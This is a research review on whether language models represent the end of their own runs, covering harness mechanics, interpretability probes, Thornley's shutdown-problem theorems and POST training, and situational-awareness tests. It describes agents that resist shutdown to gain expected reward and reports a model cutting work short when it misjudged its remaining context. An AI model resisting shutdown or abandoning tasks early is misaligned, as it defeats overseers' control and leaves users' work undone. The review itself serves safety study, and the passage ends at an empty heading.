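# Do language models internally represent their own termination? A review of the evidence

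## How a language model's run can end, and how researchers look inside a model

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train these networks on large amounts of text, then train them further to answer in the role of a helpful assistant. Increasingly, they also let the models work alone for long stretches, searching the web, editing files or running programs. A run is a model's work on one conversation or task, from the first input to the last output. It can end because the model finishes its answer, a limit cuts it off mid-sentence, an operator stops the process, or the company withdraws the model from service.

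Language models talk fluently about how their runs can end, as expected given how much people have written about machines being switched off. This fluency does not show whether anything inside a model tracks the end of its own run. That question matters in AI safety because some proposals for agents that would not resist shutdown depend on giving them particular preferences about how long they run, and a system can hardly have preferences about a quantity it does not represent in any form.

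### Tokens, and the software around the model

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, software turns the prompt into tokens, the model produces new tokens one after another, and software turns those back into text (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). At each step, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

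One entry in a language model's vocabulary, the end-of-sequence token, stands for no text. The model gives it a probability at every step, as it does any other token. When the software running the model draws this token, it stops requesting more. So even when a model finishes an answer, the software ends the run.

That surrounding program is the harness. In Codex, the harness sends the model a prompt and gets back either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request to run something, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This loop can repeat hundreds of times before the model writes a message to the user instead, which ends the turn and returns control to the user. The prompt cannot grow forever, because every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take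 into account at once, including its own output. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, most current Claude models have a window of a million tokens, and some older ones have a window of 200,000.

When a model stops depends heavily on the text so far. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Stop reasons and fallback*, if a developer's program adds user text after every tool result, Claude sometimes follows the pattern and ends its turn at once, with a response of two or three tokens and no content. Sending the same history back unchanged does not help, but adding a new user message asking Claude to continue may.

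### The endings

| Ending | Who or what causes it | What word of it could reach the model |
|---|---|---|
| A response ends | The model, by emitting the end-of-sequence token | The model itself computes the token's probability at every step |
| Token cutoff | The developer who set the cap | Nothing from the cap alone; a prompt or a countdown can mention a limit |
| Full context window | The provider's software, at the model's maximum | The length of the text so far and, for some models, a running count |
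| Context summarised and continued | The harness or the provider's server | Possibly a warning before, and the summary itself after |
| Task declared done | The model, by writing a closing message and requesting no more tools | Its own message |
| Process killed | An operator, an automatic timeout or a fault | Nothing, unless a written warning came first |
| Conversation never resumed | The user, by not writing again | Nothing, except a goodbye |
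| Model retired | The company that runs it | News in the prompt, or an interview beforehand |
| Weights deleted | Whoever holds the files | The same channels as for retirement |

Finishing a response and declaring a task done are chosen endings. "Chosen" here means only that the model's own output causes the ending, and doesn't imply deliberation. The other endings in the table are imposed, meaning that something outside the model causes them. A model could track chosen endings very well without tracking imposed ones at all. It has to predict the end-of-sequence token to write a decent answer, and training constantly corrects that prediction, but ordinary text prediction doesn't require it to anticipate that a server is about to lose power.

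Some endings are hard to classify as either the model's own or imposed from outside. Developers can specify a stop sequence, such as "END", and the software halts when the model writes it. The model's output triggers the stop, but the model may have written the string for some other reason. Anthropic also lists "refusal" among the reasons Claude stops, and describes it as Claude declining to respond. However, safety classifiers return that signal, so it is closer to an imposed ending than its name suggests.

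A token cutoff can end a run without the model receiving any information about it. Anthropic gives the example of a request to explain quantum physics with a cap of ten tokens. The cap is a number in the developer's request, and the developer's program receives the reason for stopping afterwards. Unless someone also writes the limit into the text the model reads, the model gets the same input as it would with a cap of ten thousand.

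Developers can give a model a countdown of the tokens left for its task. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature that inserts this countdown into the conversation so that the model can wrap up in time. The budget is advisory, and Claude may overrun it. A separate setting enforces a hard cap, which can cut off a response while the countdown still shows plenty of tokens left. Even a model that reads the countdown correctly may therefore not know when its run will end.

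The context window is a similar case. With Claude Sonnet 5 and a few earlier models, Anthropic inserts a running count of tokens after each tool call (for instance, 35,000 of 200,000 used and 165,000 remaining). Most of its newer models do not get this count. Only some of the company's models can therefore answer a question about how much room is left by reading the number in their context.

A run often continues after the context window fills. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes the usual method. When the input passes a threshold, the server has the model summarise the conversation, stores the summary, and continues the response from there, then drops the earlier messages. Codex does something comparable. The harness determines how much the model is told about this. The evaluation harness from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, can warn a model to save its notes before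 compaction. Anthropic advises developers to tell Claude in the prompt that compaction will happen, because otherwise Claude sometimes tries to wrap up its work as the limit approaches.

When a user abandons a conversation, another ending in the table, the model has no opportunity to detect it. Codex keeps its requests stateless and sends the whole history each time, as Bolin explains. After the model's last message, nothing runs until the user writes again. If the user never does, the model's final token is no different from one followed by a temporary pause. Killing a process is more abrupt, but it also gives the model no signal, because the computation stops between one step and the next.

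Developers can announce a model's retirement months ahead. Training has already fixed the model's weights by then, so the announcement can reach the model only through its prompt. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to interview each model about its development and use when deprecating it, which makes retirement one of the few imposed endings with an official channel for telling the model.

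### Several endings in one session

A single coding session can contain several of these events. Anthropic gives an example in which a developer asks Claude to audit a repository for security issues, with a budget of 100,000 tokens. Claude thinks, requests a command that checks for known vulnerabilities, and ends its first response after 5,000 tokens. The developer's program runs the command and returns 2,800 tokens of output. Claude uses another 4,000 tokens to request a search of the code for a risky function, then stops again. The search returns 1,200 tokens. In its third response, Claude writes a 6,000-token report and ends its turn, which completes the task with about 81,000 tokens unused.

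Now suppose the repository is much larger, and the history fills the context window before Claude gets to the report. The server replaces the history with a summary and the loop continues, without resetting Anthropic's countdown. The program on the developer's machine keeps running throughout, and will still be running when the developer types a follow-up question or closes the laptop. Asking a model during this process whether it is "about to end" is therefore ambiguous unless the question specifies which ending.

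### Weights, instance and persona

Researchers also need to specify what ends. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, distinguish several candidates to ask which, if any, could be a mind, and the same distinctions are useful for discussing termination. The weights are the numbers set by training, and all copies of a model share them. An instance is the model as it operates in one run, whichever machines do the computing (Beckmann and Butlin call this a virtual instance). A persona is a character that the model plays, with a stable profile of apparent beliefs, values and traits. In commercial models, the default persona is the helpful assistant.

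An abandoned conversation ends an instance and leaves the weights untouched. Retirement usually does the same. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Claude Opus 3 was the first to go through the full retirement process, on January 5, 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The essay *Model weight preservation* welcomes the policy as a precedent but argues that the case for it as a direct benefit to models is weaker than it first seems. One reason for doubt is that storing the weights does not continue an instance, and the instance may be what has something to lose.

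Even a killed process need not be the end of an instance. While a model works through a text, it stores intermediate results for each token, which later steps draw on. When a conversation moves to another server, the standard practice is to rebuild these results from the transcript, and the same model reproduces them almost exactly. Beckmann and Butlin think one can read this either as a single instance that continues or as a new one that reconstructs its predecessor's history. A switch to a different model is a real break on their account, because the new weights cannot use the old results. Compaction looks worse than a crash by this standard, since the model then rebuilds from a summary and no longer has the original text. (OpenAI's version passes on an encrypted item that carries earlier state forward, and OpenAI does not intend people to be able to read it.)

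Some philosophers deny that there is any lasting thing in a language model's run that could end. Jonathan Birch, whose view Beckmann and Butlin try to answer, holds that too little connects one computational step to the next. I think the question of whether such a system represents its own termination doesn't depend on that dispute, since a chess program can keep track of its clock without being a subject.

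A persona can end while the run continues, for instance when a user finishes a story and asks for a recipe. Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, makes the general point that different bearers can have the same character and that one bearer can persist through a change of character. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) applies the idea of role-play to apparent self-awareness. On that view, a model that pleads against being switched off may be producing text that fits its character. Such talk is good evidence about the character but much weaker evidence about what the network tracks.

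### Hidden states, probes and steering

Researchers who want evidence beyond what a model says examine the numbers inside the network. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and successive layers update that vector until the last layer yields the probabilities for the next token. The intermediate vectors are called hidden states. Beckmann and Butlin describe an example from Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who had Claude write a line to rhyme with one about grabbing a carrot. Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." A pattern in the hidden states that represents "rabbit" was already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the new line.

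A probe is a small, separate model that researchers train to estimate some quantity from the hidden states. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in a hidden state *h* by a learned coefficient and adds the results to a constant, giving the estimate *w · h + b*. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Gilg and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the hidden states that tracks how much a model likes a task. In the default assistant, this direction is strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email, but under an evil persona it becomes strongly active for phishing. The probe therefore tracks the preferences of the model's current persona. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

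Steering tests whether a model uses a direction found in its hidden states. Researchers add the direction *v* to the hidden state *h* while the model runs, so that *h* becomes *h + αv*, where *α* sets the strength, and watch whether behaviour changes. Loi describes how Chen and colleagues (2025) did this for sycophancy, the habit of flattering and agreeing with the user. They took the difference between hidden states from sycophantic and contrasting behaviour as their direction. Adding it can make the model more sycophantic, and subtracting it can make the model less so. A null result is harder to interpret, because researchers may have added the direction at the wrong layer. Beckmann and Butlin report that for traits like these the effect peaks in a narrow band of middle layers and nearly disappears in late ones.

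For termination, the question is whether the hidden states contain a variable that tracks the end of the run. Such a variable would change as the last output approaches or as an outside cutoff becomes likely, even when nobody has mentioned shutdown, and it would affect what the model does. The alternative is that the model has only a general concept of shutdown, learned from text, that becomes active when shutdown is mentioned, as readily in a story about a robot as in a warning about the model's own process. The rabbit example shows that a model can carry information about text it has not yet written. It is limited evidence about termination, though, because the model itself produced the end of the line, which was only seven words away, while the end of a run can be further off or imposed from outside.

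## What preferences over trajectory lengths require an agent to represent

Preferences about how long to run have a precise role in research on the shutdown problem. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) defines this as the problem of designing an agent that (1) shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, (2) doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and (3) otherwise pursues its goals competently. Some agents need no special design to stay under control. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero is one, because it has no information that people could switch it off and no way of stopping them. The problem becomes difficult when agents know about the button and can influence whether someone presses it.

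### When an agent will go for the button

In Thornley's framework, the agent takes one action per time step. A trajectory is a full sequence of states and actions, and a lottery is a probability distribution over trajectories. The probabilities are the agent's own beliefs, which may be wrong.

Suppose the agent has three options. It can leave the button alone, in which case the probability of a press is *g*. It can try to prevent the press, which lowers the probability to *f*, or try to cause it, which raises the probability to *h*. Its choice makes no other difference to the future. Write *P* for the lottery that the agent predicts if someone presses the button, and *U* for the one it predicts if nobody does. With 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 as example values of *f*, *g* and *h*, the options are:

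- Prevent: 0.1 *P* + 0.9 *U*
- Leave: 0.5 *P* + 0.5 *U*
- Cause: 0.9 *P* + 0.1 *U*

An agent that prefers *U* to *P* will choose Prevent, because that gives it the best chance of *U*, and an agent that prefers *P* to *U* will choose Cause. Leaving the button alone is never the best option for an agent that prefers one to the other.

That is the core of Thornley's First Theorem, which holds for any agent that meets six conditions. The agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available, and its preferences are transitive. It prefers a higher chance of whatever it prefers, and doesn't mind shifts of probability between outcomes it is indifferent between. It cares about having tampered with the button only because of the results.

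The remaining condition, Backward Induction, requires the agent to predict, for each action it could take now and each state that could follow, which lottery it would then choose or get. The agent uses these predictions to work out what each present action would lead to. Without this condition, an agent could prefer to keep running and still ignore the button, because it would not connect the button to the outcome it prefers. Thornley doubts that we could avoid the theorem by dropping this condition, since an agent that doesn't think even one timestep ahead is unlikely to be useful.

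Thornley assumes only that we can model the agent *as if* it had beliefs and preferences, even though Backward Induction seems to describe what goes on inside the agent. For example, MuZero acts as if it knows that rooks are worth more than knights. That is enough for Thornley's purposes, but it doesn't show that MuZero has an internal variable for the value of a rook.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, does not dispute Backward Induction, although he considers the existing experiments weak support for fears of catastrophic shutdown resistance. He focuses instead on the distinction between conditional and unconditional preferences, using the example of his dog, which picks something up on a walk and drops it when asked. An agent with preferences like the dog's would need to represent the request, but not how long it was going to run.

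### Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories

Thornley's Second Theorem shows why it is hard to build an agent with complete preferences that has no preference about when it shuts down. If an agent's preferences are complete, then whenever it lacks a preference between two options, it is exactly indifferent between them, so any improvement to one makes the agent prefer that option.

His example is an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short or a long trajectory. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer, at least among trajectories of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short trajectory with a long one, and under the theorem's conditions the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of them. For instance, if it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short trajectory and 2 in a long one, it must prefer 3 facts in a long trajectory to 3 in a short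 one. So in at least 30 of the 36 pairs, the agent has a reason to make the button more or less likely to be pressed.

The proposed way out is to give up completeness. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, suggests training agents to satisfy Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST:

1. When two trajectories have the same length, the agent often prefers one to the other.
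2. When their lengths differ, it never does.

Two trajectories have the same length if shutdown comes after the same number of timesteps in both. An agent prefers *X* to *Y*, in the technical sense used here, if it would reliably choose *X* when offered the two, and lacks a preference between them if it would choose at random.

Ordinary preferences can follow this pattern. Someone might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, and still always choose mint with chips over plain mint. A POST-agent is more extreme, because no improvement, however large, gives it a preference between trajectories of different lengths.

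Thornley argues that such an agent would not toss a coin between allowing shutdown and resisting it, because a competent agent in the real world never chooses between options whose trajectory lengths are certain. Whatever it does, it should assign at least a tiny probability to every length that might occur, since standard updating on evidence can never raise a probability of zero. All its options therefore cover the same lengths and differ in how probable each length is.

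For choices of that kind, Thornley derives a condition he calls Neutrality, under which the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between lengths. The derivation needs a further principle, which he also illustrates with ice cream: if you lack a preference among the flavours on a prize wheel, you won't pay the seller a dollar to rig the spin.

To see how this removes the incentive to resist, take a misaligned agent that cares only about paperclips.

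| Option | Shutdown at timestep 2 | Shutdown at timestep 3 | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

By resisting shutdown, the agent gives up one paperclip early on but makes a longer run much more likely. An agent that maximises expected paperclips therefore resists. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each trajectory length. If shutdown comes at timestep 2, the agent gets 1 paperclip by allowing it and 0 by resisting. If shutdown comes at timestep 3, it gets 3 by allowing and 2 by resisting. The neutral agent allows shutdown because doing so gives more paperclips at each length.

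The argument only works when resisting shutdown is costly in this sense. Thornley thinks it almost always is, since time and computing power spent on resisting can't also be used to make paperclips, but he discusses exceptions. In one, the agent would take surviving after resisting as evidence that it is powerful. If it resists and is still running at timestep 2, it therefore expects to make 10 paperclips then instead of 2. For shutdown at timestep 3, this means resisting gives 10 paperclips and allowing shutdown gives 3. Neither option is better at both trajectory lengths, so Neutrality no longer determines the choice.

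### Measuring it

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) turned each half of POST into a score and trained simple agents on both scores. The agents move around small grids collecting coins. Each episode ends after a fixed number of steps unless the agent walks over a button that delays the end.

The Neutrality score measures how randomly the agent chooses between lengths. It is the Shannon entropy of the distribution over lengths *L*:

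Neutrality = −Σ Pr(*L* = *l*) × log₂ Pr(*L* = *l*)

The Usefulness score is the fraction of the available coins that the agent collects, where "available" depends on the length it has chosen:

Usefulness = Σ Pr(*L* = *l*) × E(*C* | *L* = *l*) / max E(*C* | *L* = *l*)

Both sums run over the possible lengths *l*. *C* is the value of the coins collected, slightly discounted for delay, and the maximum is the highest value any policy could achieve at that length.

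In a grid with two trajectory lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time has a Neutrality score of 1 bit, the maximum for two options. If it chooses one length 90% of the time, the score falls to about 0.47 bits. If the agent collects everything available on the short length but only 75% on the long one, its Usefulness is 0.875 (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.75) when it chooses each length half the time, and 0.975 when it chooses the short length 90% of the time. Usefulness therefore rewards an agent for favoring the length on which it performs better, so the two scores need to be read together.

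The training method, Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), has the agent repeat the same grid many times and pays less for lengths it has already chosen often. In the *i*th repetition, the reward for a coin of value *c* is

λ^(*N* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

where λ is a constant below 1, *N* is how often the agent has already chosen its current length, *k* is the number of possible lengths, and *m* is the most it could collect at that length. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that has taken the short length twice in a row gets 0.9 times the normal reward for taking it again, and about 1.11 times for switching. It can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't simply alternate. The best it can do is choose a length at random and then collect as much as possible. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises this reward gets the top score on both measures.

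### What the agent would have to keep track of

An agent that reasons its way to neutral behaviour, as in the paperclip table, needs a criterion for when a trajectory has ended so that it can sort possible futures by length. It also needs some model of how its actions shift the probability of each length, so that it can tell that disabling a button affects its running time and tidying up a file doesn't. Finally, it needs to compare outcomes within a length, so that it can tell that 3 paperclips are better than 2 if shutdown comes at timestep 3.

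To apply Neutrality, an agent has to know which trajectory lengths are possible and what it would get at each, but not how likely each one is. An agent that resists shutdown to increase its expected paperclips does need the probabilities, because the totals of 1.8 and 1.2 depend on them. So evidence that a model closely tracks its own chance of being shut down would fit a tendency to resist at least as well as it would fit neutrality.

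Formal models usually specify what counts as the end of a trajectory. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), each act includes a shutdown variable *a*, which the agent sets to 0 to block its own shutdown or to 1 to cause it. A language model has no such variable among its inputs and would have to work out from text which events count as the end.

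### Which length?

For a language model, "length" could mean several things. In Anthropic's example of a security audit, Claude gave three responses of 5,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens. Thornley notes that the frequency of an agent's actions determines the length of a timestep, so the audit took 15,000 timesteps if each token is an action, or three if each response is. If the trajectory lasts until someone kills the process, it hadn't ended when Claude delivered its report.

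The choice of unit changes what POST permits. A more thorough audit might also take three responses but use 30,000 tokens. If length is measured in responses, the two audits are equally long, and a POST-agent may always prefer the thorough one. If length is measured in tokens, the audits differ in length, and an agent that is certain of both outcomes must choose between them at random.

It also matters which endings count as shutdown. If finishing an answer counted, a model that satisfied POST would choose at random between a one-word reply and an essay, whatever the user had asked for. Shutdown therefore has to exclude endings the model chooses, which fits Thornley's definition of trajectory length as the number of timesteps until the agent is shut down. The endings imposed on a model also occur on different timescales. A token cap limits one response, closing a conversation ends an instance,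 and retirement withdraws the weights from service months after any particular instance has finished. A model could be neutral about token caps but not about retirement.

Helper processes complicate the count further. If a coding agent launches a helper that keeps working after the agent has stopped, an observer has to decide whether the trajectory is over. *Human Control* (2023) examines utility indifference, an older proposal that adjusts an agent's utilities so that it neither gains nor loses from a shutdown instruction. Such agents don't prepare for receiving the instruction, so they may build subagents that won't obey it. Thornley replies that the easiest helper to make is a copy, which would inherit the original's neutrality. That seems right for copies, but it doesn't cover helpers without preferences, such as a script that restarts a server.

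### What comes after the end

Two formal treatments make opposite assumptions about what follows the last step. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, model how people choose between short clips of an agent's behaviour. The clip stops, but the activity in it carries on. In their example, a robot is looking for treasure and each step costs 1. One clip costs 1 and heads for the left edge of a grid, and the other costs 2 and brings the robot closer to the treasure. Adding up the rewards favours the cheaper clip, yet many people would sensibly choose the other. Marklund and Van Roy therefore score a clip by its rewards plus an estimate of what comes later:

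Σ *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) + *V*(*s*_T)

Here *r* is the reward at each step and *V* is the value that the person expects from the final state onwards. A trajectory that ends in shutdown has no later steps for *V* to cover. This matters for experiments that ask a language model to choose between, for example, a 10-step task and a 50-step task. Unless the prompt makes clear that nothing follows, the model may treat both as clips, and a preference for the shorter task may only reflect the value of starting the next one sooner.

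Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, treat the end as final. They study idealised agents that predict their next percept, meaning an observation together with a reward. The predicted probabilities may add up to less than 1, and Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of death:

*L* = 1 − Σ ν(*e* | history, action)

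where ν(*e* | history, action) is the probability of percept *e*. If an agent expects one percept with probability 0.7, another with probability 0.2 and no others, it has a 0.1 chance of dying at that step.

"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" proves that, for an agent that maximises reward, death is equivalent to entering a permanent state with a reward of zero. An agent whose rewards lie between 0 and 1 therefore avoids certain death. Subtracting 1 from every reward would normally make no difference to an agent's choices, but here it makes death the best option, because the rewards for staying alive now lie between -1 and 0.

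Learning about death is harder. AIXI, a theoretical agent that learns from experience, only gets evidence from the steps it survives, so it becomes ever more confident that its actual course of action is safe, even when it isn't. If it is comparing a world with a 10% risk of death per step to one with no risk, surviving ten steps cuts the odds of the risky world to about 35% of what they were, and surviving fifty cuts them to about 0.5%. AIXI may still believe that some other action, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

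These agents are incomputable, and Martin and colleagues warn that real ones may behave differently, but the comparison with language models is still useful. A language model's next-token probabilities always sum to 1, so there is no missing probability to represent death. The end-of-sequence token represents an ending the model chooses, but no token represents its process being killed. If a model tracks imposed endings, it has to do so in its hidden states. Ordinary text prediction does little to encourage this, but token limits during reinforcement learning may, since a truncated answer can lose reward.

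### Can an agent do without the variable?

An agent could satisfy POST without any internal variable for length, because POST is a condition on choices and very different mechanisms can produce the same choices. For example, at each step a grid agent observes its two coordinates and whether each coin and the delay button are still there. It has no clock and isn't given the length of the episode, which only the training program tracks. Its policy is a table with one set of action probabilities for each observation. Such a table can be neutral by giving the agent even odds of pressing the button, and useful by sending it to one coin if the button is gone and to another if it isn't.

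Martin and colleagues similarly infer that an agent can reason effectively about death without explicitly representing it. Their agent behaves as if dying had a reward of zero, though it doesn't represent that value anywhere.

The best reply appeals to generalisation. A missing button is a good stand-in for a long episode if nothing else affects length. But in a grid where a lever delays the end instead, the same agent's table has no entry for the lever. A deployed language model might face a timeout, a revoked password, an email from an operator or a kind of shutdown that never came up in training. To treat all of these neutrally *because* of their effect on length, it would need something inside it that they all affect.

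That makes a shared variable likely in a capable neutral agent, but doesn't prove that there is one. A model might instead learn a broad habit of leaving infrastructure alone, which would look like neutrality in most tests. Or it might not represent a new mechanism at all, just as MuZero doesn't represent its power supply, and so it wouldn't deliberately use resources to influence it. It could still interfere by accident. Thornley imagines a neutral agent that builds its paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button because the site is convenient. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland et al., 2026) reports that DReST training carries over to unseen tasks in language models, but we can't determine from choices alone which of these explanations is correct.

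### Five tests for a representation of termination

Deciding between these explanations takes evidence about the model's insides as well as its behaviour. A representation of termination that could support preferences over lengths should pass five tests:

1. It is decodable. A simple probe can estimate from the hidden states how near or how likely the end is, and does so better than a guess based on the length or topic of the text.
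2. It is accurate for imposed endings. The estimate responds to cutoffs, timeouts and closures of which the model had some evidence, as well as to its own plans for finishing.
3. It is about the model itself. The estimate changes when the model's own process is due to stop, and doesn't change in the same way when the prompt concerns a robot in a story or another company's server.
4. The model uses it. Changing the representation changes what the model does, in the direction that the supposed meaning predicts.
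5. It is stable across wording and role. The same representation responds to "shutdown", to "this session closes at five" and to a bare countdown, whether the model is playing an assistant or a pirate.

Success on the first test can be misleading, because a probe is itself a trained model and can learn things that the hidden states don't make explicit. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained the same kind of probe on a real task, such as labelling words as nouns or verbs, and on a meaningless one, in which each word had a fixed label picked at random. A probe can only do well on the meaningless task by memorising which word goes with which label. The gap between the two accuracies, which they call selectivity, indicates how much of the probe's success reflects the representation. Small neural networks used as probes learned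 the random labels rather well. Linear probes did much worse on the random labels but were nearly as accurate as the neural networks on the real task.

A similar control for termination would assign each type of request a made-up length, such as 700 tokens for every haiku and 40 for every code audit. If a probe predicts these lengths for new haikus and audits as well as it predicts their real lengths, it may only be detecting the type of request.

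Even a selective probe does not settle the fourth test, because its accuracy shows only a correlation, as Belinkov (2022) points out in *Probing Classifiers*. For example, hidden states might encode the number of tokens so far just because the model tracks word order. An observer could combine that number with a known limit to predict a cutoff, even if the model never does.

Steering can supply the missing evidence, but the expected result depends on the kind of agent. In a model that resists shutdown, raising the represented chance of an early end should make it willing to give up more to prevent one. A neutral model should still be willing to give up nothing, though the change might affect how it works at a given length, for instance by leading it to save its notes sooner. A researcher who looked only for resistance would find no effect in the neutral model and could wrongly conclude that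 it had no representation of its ending.

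## Tests of self-knowledge: can models say where they are in a run and how much is left?

The easiest way to find out whether a model tracks the end of its run is to ask. If a user interrupts a coding agent and asks how many tokens it has left, it may well reply with a number. That number may be based on a fact learned in training, for instance that models like it have a context window of 200,000 tokens. It may come from a count that the harness wrote into the context a few lines earlier. Or it may be an estimate from hidden states that reflect how much text the model has processed and how much work remains.

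Estimates matter most for the five tests, because a model that can only copy a number from its prompt cannot anticipate an unannounced ending. Two changes to an experiment help distinguish estimates from recalled facts and from numbers read in the context. One is to repeat the question later in the run, because a recalled fact stays the same while the true answer changes. The other is to remove the count from the context or replace it with a false one, which should ruin an answer that the model was reading but leave an estimate mostly intact.

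### General tests of situational awareness

Situational awareness is the usual name for a model's knowledge of what it is and the circumstances it is running in. Laine and colleagues tested for it in 2024 with the Situational Awareness Dataset, and Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published their own evaluations in 2025. A newer benchmark, *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), uses parts of the 2024 dataset for three of the fifteen abilities it tests.

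One of the three abilities is knowing what a language model can't do. In a sample question, the model has to choose whether it could more viably persuade someone by replying thoughtfully to their messages or by relying on its charm, wit and beauty. Another is recognising its own writing. The model compares an original text with a continuation and picks the one it more likely wrote. The third is judging which stage it is in, such as fine-tuning, evaluation or deployment. For example, the model might have to say whether its answer is likely to feed into an evaluation of its capabilities.

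Li and colleagues ran 18 models on all 14,381 questions. Overall scores ranged from 45.8 to 66.1 out of 100, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest. They also gave 153 of the questions to 36 people. On that subset, the best model scored 66.8 and the median model 57.9, while the engineers among the participants averaged 66.7. Judging the stage was the only ability on which the median model beat the human groups. On self-awareness, even the weakest human group scored about 50% higher than the median model. But the self-awareness scores cover only two abilities, and for one of them, recognising one's own writing, Li and colleagues set the human score at 100% after a pilot. The models are also fairly old by now. The newest, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came out in 2025.

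None of the fifteen abilities concerns the end of the model's own run, the size of its context window or whether it will remember the conversation. Li and colleagues mention shutdown only in their discussion of ethics, as one of the ordinary operations that would matter morally if models were conscious. Judging the stage comes closest, but a model can recognise a passage as typical of an evaluation without being able to predict how long the evaluation will last.

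Asking a model about its memory probably wouldn't test whether it tracks the end of its run. A model that says it won't remember this conversation next week may just be repeating what its training text said about chatbots. The correct answer also stays the same throughout the run, whereas a variable that tracks the end of the run has to change as the run goes on.

### Counting the tokens so far

The room left in a context window is the window's size minus the number of tokens already in it, so a model could misjudge the room left by being wrong about either number.

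Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Context Language Models*, tested whether models can tell how full their context is. They build agents that edit their own context as if it were a file, and such an agent needs to notice when the file is getting full. They gave three models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, the same 50 inputs of varying length and asked each model how many tokens were in its context. On longer inputs, the models repeatedly gave the same few figures, such as 6,200, 9,800 or 10,400 tokens. Shao and colleagues suspect that the models learned these figures from token counts in their training data, which would make the answers closer to recall than to estimation. GPT-5.4 came closest to the true counts, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet tended to guess too low.

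The researchers then placed a correct token count a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through the input. The estimates improved, and they improved more when the count came later. But a later count would help even a model that simply copied it, which weakens this as evidence of estimation. In a 12,000-token input, copying the count from the three-quarter mark would give an error of 3,000 tokens, compared with 9,000 from the one-quarter mark.

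Poor answers don't show that the information is missing from the network, because the hidden states may carry a fairly good token count that the model can't put into words. The next section covers probes for this kind of information.

Shao and colleagues also ran agents on a benchmark of terminal-based coding tasks, where a request that exceeded a budget of 32,000 tokens ended the run. An agent could avoid this by deleting old material from its context. The larger of two Qwen models did so 2.6 times per task on average, and its context typically peaked at 17,600 tokens. The smaller one made no edits in half of the tasks and typically peaked at 30,200, just under the limit. This difference doesn't establish that the larger model anticipated the cutoff. The standard version of the harness reports the current context size with every tool result, so the model could read how full its context was.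 It may also have deleted material out of habit, rather than to avoid the cutoff.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its context window

*Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes how Cognition adapted its coding agent, Devin, to a new model. Cognition noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently as it approached the limit of its context window. The model summarised its progress unprompted and became more decisive about wrapping up tasks. It also took shortcuts or left work unfinished when it apparently estimated that it was near the limit, even with plenty of room left.

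Other habits changed in the same direction. The model wrote more notes to itself near the end of its context window and when the window was shorter. It ran many tool calls in parallel early in the window and became more cautious later. Cognition called the pattern "context anxiety" and tried to suppress it with an instruction at the start of the prompt, but had to repeat the instruction at the end.

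Cognition got the model to behave normally by switching on a version with a million-token window and capping its use at 200,000 tokens. Cognition also reports that the model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and that these wrong estimates were very precise.

The fix is a clue to where the model got its information. A model with the same weights and the same input behaves the same way, apart from the randomness in drawing tokens. So if a larger window changed its behaviour early in a task, either some text about the window reached the model or the long-context version differed in some other respect. Text is a plausible explanation because Sonnet 4.5 may have received the running token count that Anthropic gives some of its models, though Cognition doesn't say whether it did. If it did, enabling the larger window would have changed the total in that text from 200,000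 to a million, and the model would have read its limit there and acted on it.

Reading the last count doesn't by itself explain why the estimates were too low. If that count showed 165,000 tokens remaining and the model has written 5,000 since, 160,000 are left, so repeating the count would give too high an estimate. An estimate that is too low would have to involve something else, such as a wrong total or an allowance for future output. Cognition suspects that training taught the model to estimate how many tokens its tool calls will produce, but this is an outsider's guess.

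Evidence on later models is mixed. When Shao and colleagues asked Claude 4.6 Sonnet how many tokens were in its context, it guessed too low. If it knew the size of its window, this error would lead it to overestimate the room left, whereas Sonnet 4.5 underestimated it. The two findings don't contradict each other, because they come from different models and different questions. Anthropic's advice to developers about compaction suggests that early wrapping-up has not disappeared.

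### Why a wrong estimate can be informative

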